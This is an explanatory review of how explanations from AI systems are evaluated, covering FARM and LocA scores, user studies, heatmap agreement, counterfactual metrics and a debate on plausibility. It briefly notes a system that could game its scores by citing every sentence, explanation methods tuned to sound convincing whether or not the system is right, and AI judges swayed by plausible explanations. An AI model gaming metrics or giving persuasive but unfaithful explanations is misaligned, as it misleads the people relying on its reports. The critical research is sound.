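Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that don't require annotators. Both measure how closely an explanation is tied to the system's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

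The fact-removal score, FARM, tests whether the answer depends on the cited sentences. The evaluator removes up to *k* of them, starting with those the system considers most relevant, and records the share of answers that change, *c*_rel. The evaluator then does the same with sentences the system did not cite, which gives *c*_irr. The score is

FARM(*k*) = *c*_rel(*k*) / (1 + *c*_irr(*k*)).

For an existing system used as a baseline, removing up to four cited sentences changed 77.1% of the answers, and removing up to four uncited sentences changed 16.4%. FARM(4) is therefore 0.771/(1 + 0.164), or 0.66.

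The answer-location score, LocA, measures how often the answer appears in the explanation. If *A* is the number of answers, *I* the number inside the cited sentences and *O* the number outside them, then

LocA = *I* / (*A* + *O*).

The Ghanzi answer counts as outside. The baseline had 67.5% of its answers inside and 11.6% outside, so its LocA is 0.60. (The shares don't add up to 100% because some answers, such as article titles, appear in neither place.)

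A system could do well on both scores by citing every sentence, since that would leave no answers outside its explanation and no uncited sentences to remove, but users would have to read ten paragraphs.

### The user study

The researchers also built two systems. "Select and Forget" chooses its supporting sentences and erases the rest before answering. The other, which they call regularised, is trained with a penalty that depends on how its answer and explanation fit together.

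The researchers recruited 40 people and showed each of them 25 questions with either one system's answers and explanations or the reference ones. The participants judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded 12.1% of the responses because the participant already knew the answer or took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes to respond.

The first five rows of the table give the systems' scores, as percentages. The last two compare users' results with those for the baseline.

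| | Baseline | Select and Forget | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Explanation recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Joint F1 (answer and explanation) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| FARM(4) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Users' correct judgements | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers that users thought correct | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |

Joint F1, which the public HotpotQA leaderboard uses to rank systems, put these three in the reverse order of how often users made correct judgements. FARM(4) and LocA put them in the same order as a ranking by how rarely users accepted wrong answers.

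Schuff and colleagues conclude that F1 is not suited to measuring how well a system explains itself. The Ghanzi example supports this better than the user study does. The paper compares 19 scores with ten measures of users' behaviour. With only three systems, about a third of those 190 pairs would rank the systems in exactly the same or the opposite order by chance. The published correlations can be reproduced from the systems' scores on all 7,405 questions in the development set, but users saw only 25. The researchers therefore didn't measure agreement and performance on the same explanations. Nobody saw the answers without explanations, and each system gave different answers, some of which may have been easier to judge.

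The table also has a result that supports agreement scores. Explanation recall, which also uses the annotators' sentences, ranked the systems in the same order as users' correct judgements did. This could also be chance, but it would make sense if a missing sentence harms users more than an unnecessary one.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), a larger follow-up, used ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each system got ratings from five of the 75 participants. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1 correlated moderately with ratings of whether the explanation showed how the system reached its answer.

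The researchers also calculated the correlations for systems submitted within 12 months of each other. For joint F1, these fell over time from moderately positive to weak, then negative. The researchers attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. That is plausible, but with only ten systems, each period contains very few. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which could weaken the correlations too.

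### Annotated image regions and free text

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is the best-known test with images. Participants had to decide whether an image classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. They all saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap of the regions that influenced the label. One experiment used ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include everyday objects, and the other used Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. After exclusions, 320 participants remained, none with special expertise.

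The researchers compared two kinds of heatmap with boxes annotators had drawn around the labelled object. GradCAM calculates its heatmap from signals inside the classifier, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence in its label. Three agreement scores recorded how much the heatmap overlapped the box, whether the overlap exceeded one half, and whether the hottest point fell inside the box.

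For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and users' accuracy were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For GradCAM on Stanford Dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These correlations come from 150 images per set, so a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.37. Some combinations of image and heatmap had only two users, and data that noisy can hide a moderate relation. The researchers also had to leave out every image the classifier got wrong, because the boxes marked the correct object rather than the one the classifier had named. The correlations therefore don't show whether the agreement score predicts how well a heatmap helps users catch errors, which is the main reason to show them one.

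The explanations also did little to help users, so there was little usefulness for the score to predict. Over all the ImageNet photographs, including misclassified ones, users were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone and 72.6% with GradCAM. They did about as well (72.1%) with a map that highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier. On Stanford Dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence (56.7% against 61.7%). Failing to help users is reason enough to reject an explanation method, whatever its agreement score.

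Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the usefulness of free-text explanations itself in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* People answered a question, read a language model's explanation, and answered again. The researchers called an explanation useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right. About 18% of the explanations were useful on one set of questions and 15% on another. The researchers also measured how similar each explanation was to the reference, and how strongly that similarity was related to usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of this relation was 0.041 for the first set and 0.055 for the second.

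The models were GPT-3 and smaller ones, all long outdated, and no control group answered the questions twice without seeing an explanation. The measure of usefulness was also crude. It counted one explanation as useful because it helped people work out that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, even though it wrongly said the movement began in the late 1600s. A reference-based score might reasonably have been lower for that explanation.

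### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different output. The metrics include how many features the explanation changes and how far it changes them. None of them uses annotators' answers, so the study is evidence about automatic scoring in general rather than about agreement scores.

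It also measured users' ratings rather than their performance. The 167 participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Such ratings can predict performance poorly, as they did in the placebic study.

Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating (*r* = 0.31). It measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new category than to examples of any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Within the datasets, some were much stronger but pointed in different directions. According to the researchers, people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. (A rating of 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and the paper doesn't say whether the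 researchers reversed the scale first. If they didn't, both preferences are the other way round, but the two datasets still disagree.)

Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. They looked most closely at satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation. Part of that is probably luck, since it was the best of 127 combinations.

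With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. The researchers argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. That is fair for a metric meant to replace user studies. But participants agreed only modestly with one another, so even a good metric could not have predicted their ratings very accurately.

### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

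Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that developers should not use plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods at all. People usually take a convincing explanation as a sign that the decision is correct. This is often sensible when the explanation comes from another person, because a wrong conclusion tends to be harder to defend. But if developers tune an explanation method to be convincing whether or not the system is right, the system's wrong decisions will come with convincing explanations too.

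Their argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, a doctor working alone is right in a share *h*, and the doctor accepts the AI's suggestion with probability *q*. If the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong suggestions, *q* is the same for both, and

team accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of *a* and *h*. With *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.7, the doctor does best by accepting every suggestion, which gives 80% accuracy and makes both her and the explanations unnecessary. But if the explanations lead her to accept 90% of the right suggestions and only 40% of the wrong ones, the team reaches 86%. The model assumes that a doctor who rejects the AI's suggestion then decides without being influenced by it, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

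They also analysed data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with an AI's help. The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded surgeons to agree with the AI, but surgeons who already agreed would also be likely to rate its heatmaps highly. A better test would look only at cases where the surgeon initially disagreed with the AI.

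*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers about images. On average, plausible explanations made the models more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but did not clearly change how well they told the two apart. This happened even when the models could answer the questions correctly themselves. People may react differently, but this is the pattern Jin and colleagues warn about.

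Others defend plausibility as an aid to understanding. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, because people can't make sense of one that clashes with their intuitions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their context than from exhaustive detail about an algorithm. Plausibility is one of its criteria, along with accuracy about the evidence and support for decisions.

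Jin and colleagues agree that familiar features make an explanation easier to understand, but deny that they are necessary. In their example, a classifier recognises a bee partly by the flowers around it. A heatmap highlighting only the flowers is puzzling, but adding a caption that names them lets a user understand what the classifier did, even though no annotator would have given that reason. This answers the claim that plausibility is a prerequisite. It also shows a risk of pursuing agreement, since an explanation tuned to match the annotators would highlight the bee and hide the classifier's flawed reliance on flowers from developers.

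*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible account can communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis to test, but is not evidence of what caused a decision. That seems right, provided users know which of these they are getting.

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues also do not treat plausibility as the final goal. They require explanations to be faithful and actionable, but also suggest treating them as arguments for people to weigh rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. These ideas are in tension. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against the patient's scan, and for that purpose the argument has to be true but doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to know whether to trust the model on the next patient.

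Jin and colleagues still see a limited use for plausibility. An evaluator can measure whether a method's explanations are more plausible when the system is right than when it is wrong. If they are, a user can treat an implausible explanation as a warning that the system may be wrong. In Jin and colleagues' earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 explanation methods.

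### When an agreement score is enough

Researchers don't need a user study to check an agreement score when the task itself is to match the annotators. If a tool is meant to show a radiologist where a tumour is, the overlap between the area it marks and outlines drawn by experts measures how well it does that.

The same overlap is a fair test of an explanation only if the classifier relies on the tumour. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation will look plausible if the model uses the object, but will get an unfairly low score if the model doesn't. An evaluator can avoid this problem by planting a cue, such as a small mark on every training image with one diagnosis. After confirming that removing the mark changes the model's output, she can score explanations by whether they find it. This compares explanations with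 a known cause of the output rather than with annotators' opinions. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind on chest X-rays, in which two of six explanation methods reliably detected a known misleading signal.

Agreement scores are also good for detecting regressions, meaning things that a software update has broken. If the average on a fixed set of items drops overnight from 0.62 to 0.31, something has changed, and the drop is worrying even if nobody knows whether the explanations were useful at 0.62. To find out whether the model or the explanation method caused the drop, the evaluator can run the old explanation code on the new model and the new code on the old model. A steady score is less informative, since faithfulness can change while agreement stays the same.

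Finally, an agreement score can replace a user study when an earlier study has shown which evidence users need. Suppose reviewers at the bank make better decisions when they see the repayment ratio and the bank's limit. The evaluator can then make those two items the reference and score new systems by recall, with a cap on explanation length so that a system can't score well by citing the whole file. This works as long as the reviewers and their task stay much the same. Once developers start tuning their systems to the score, or the bank changes its lending rules, the evaluator should run the user study again.
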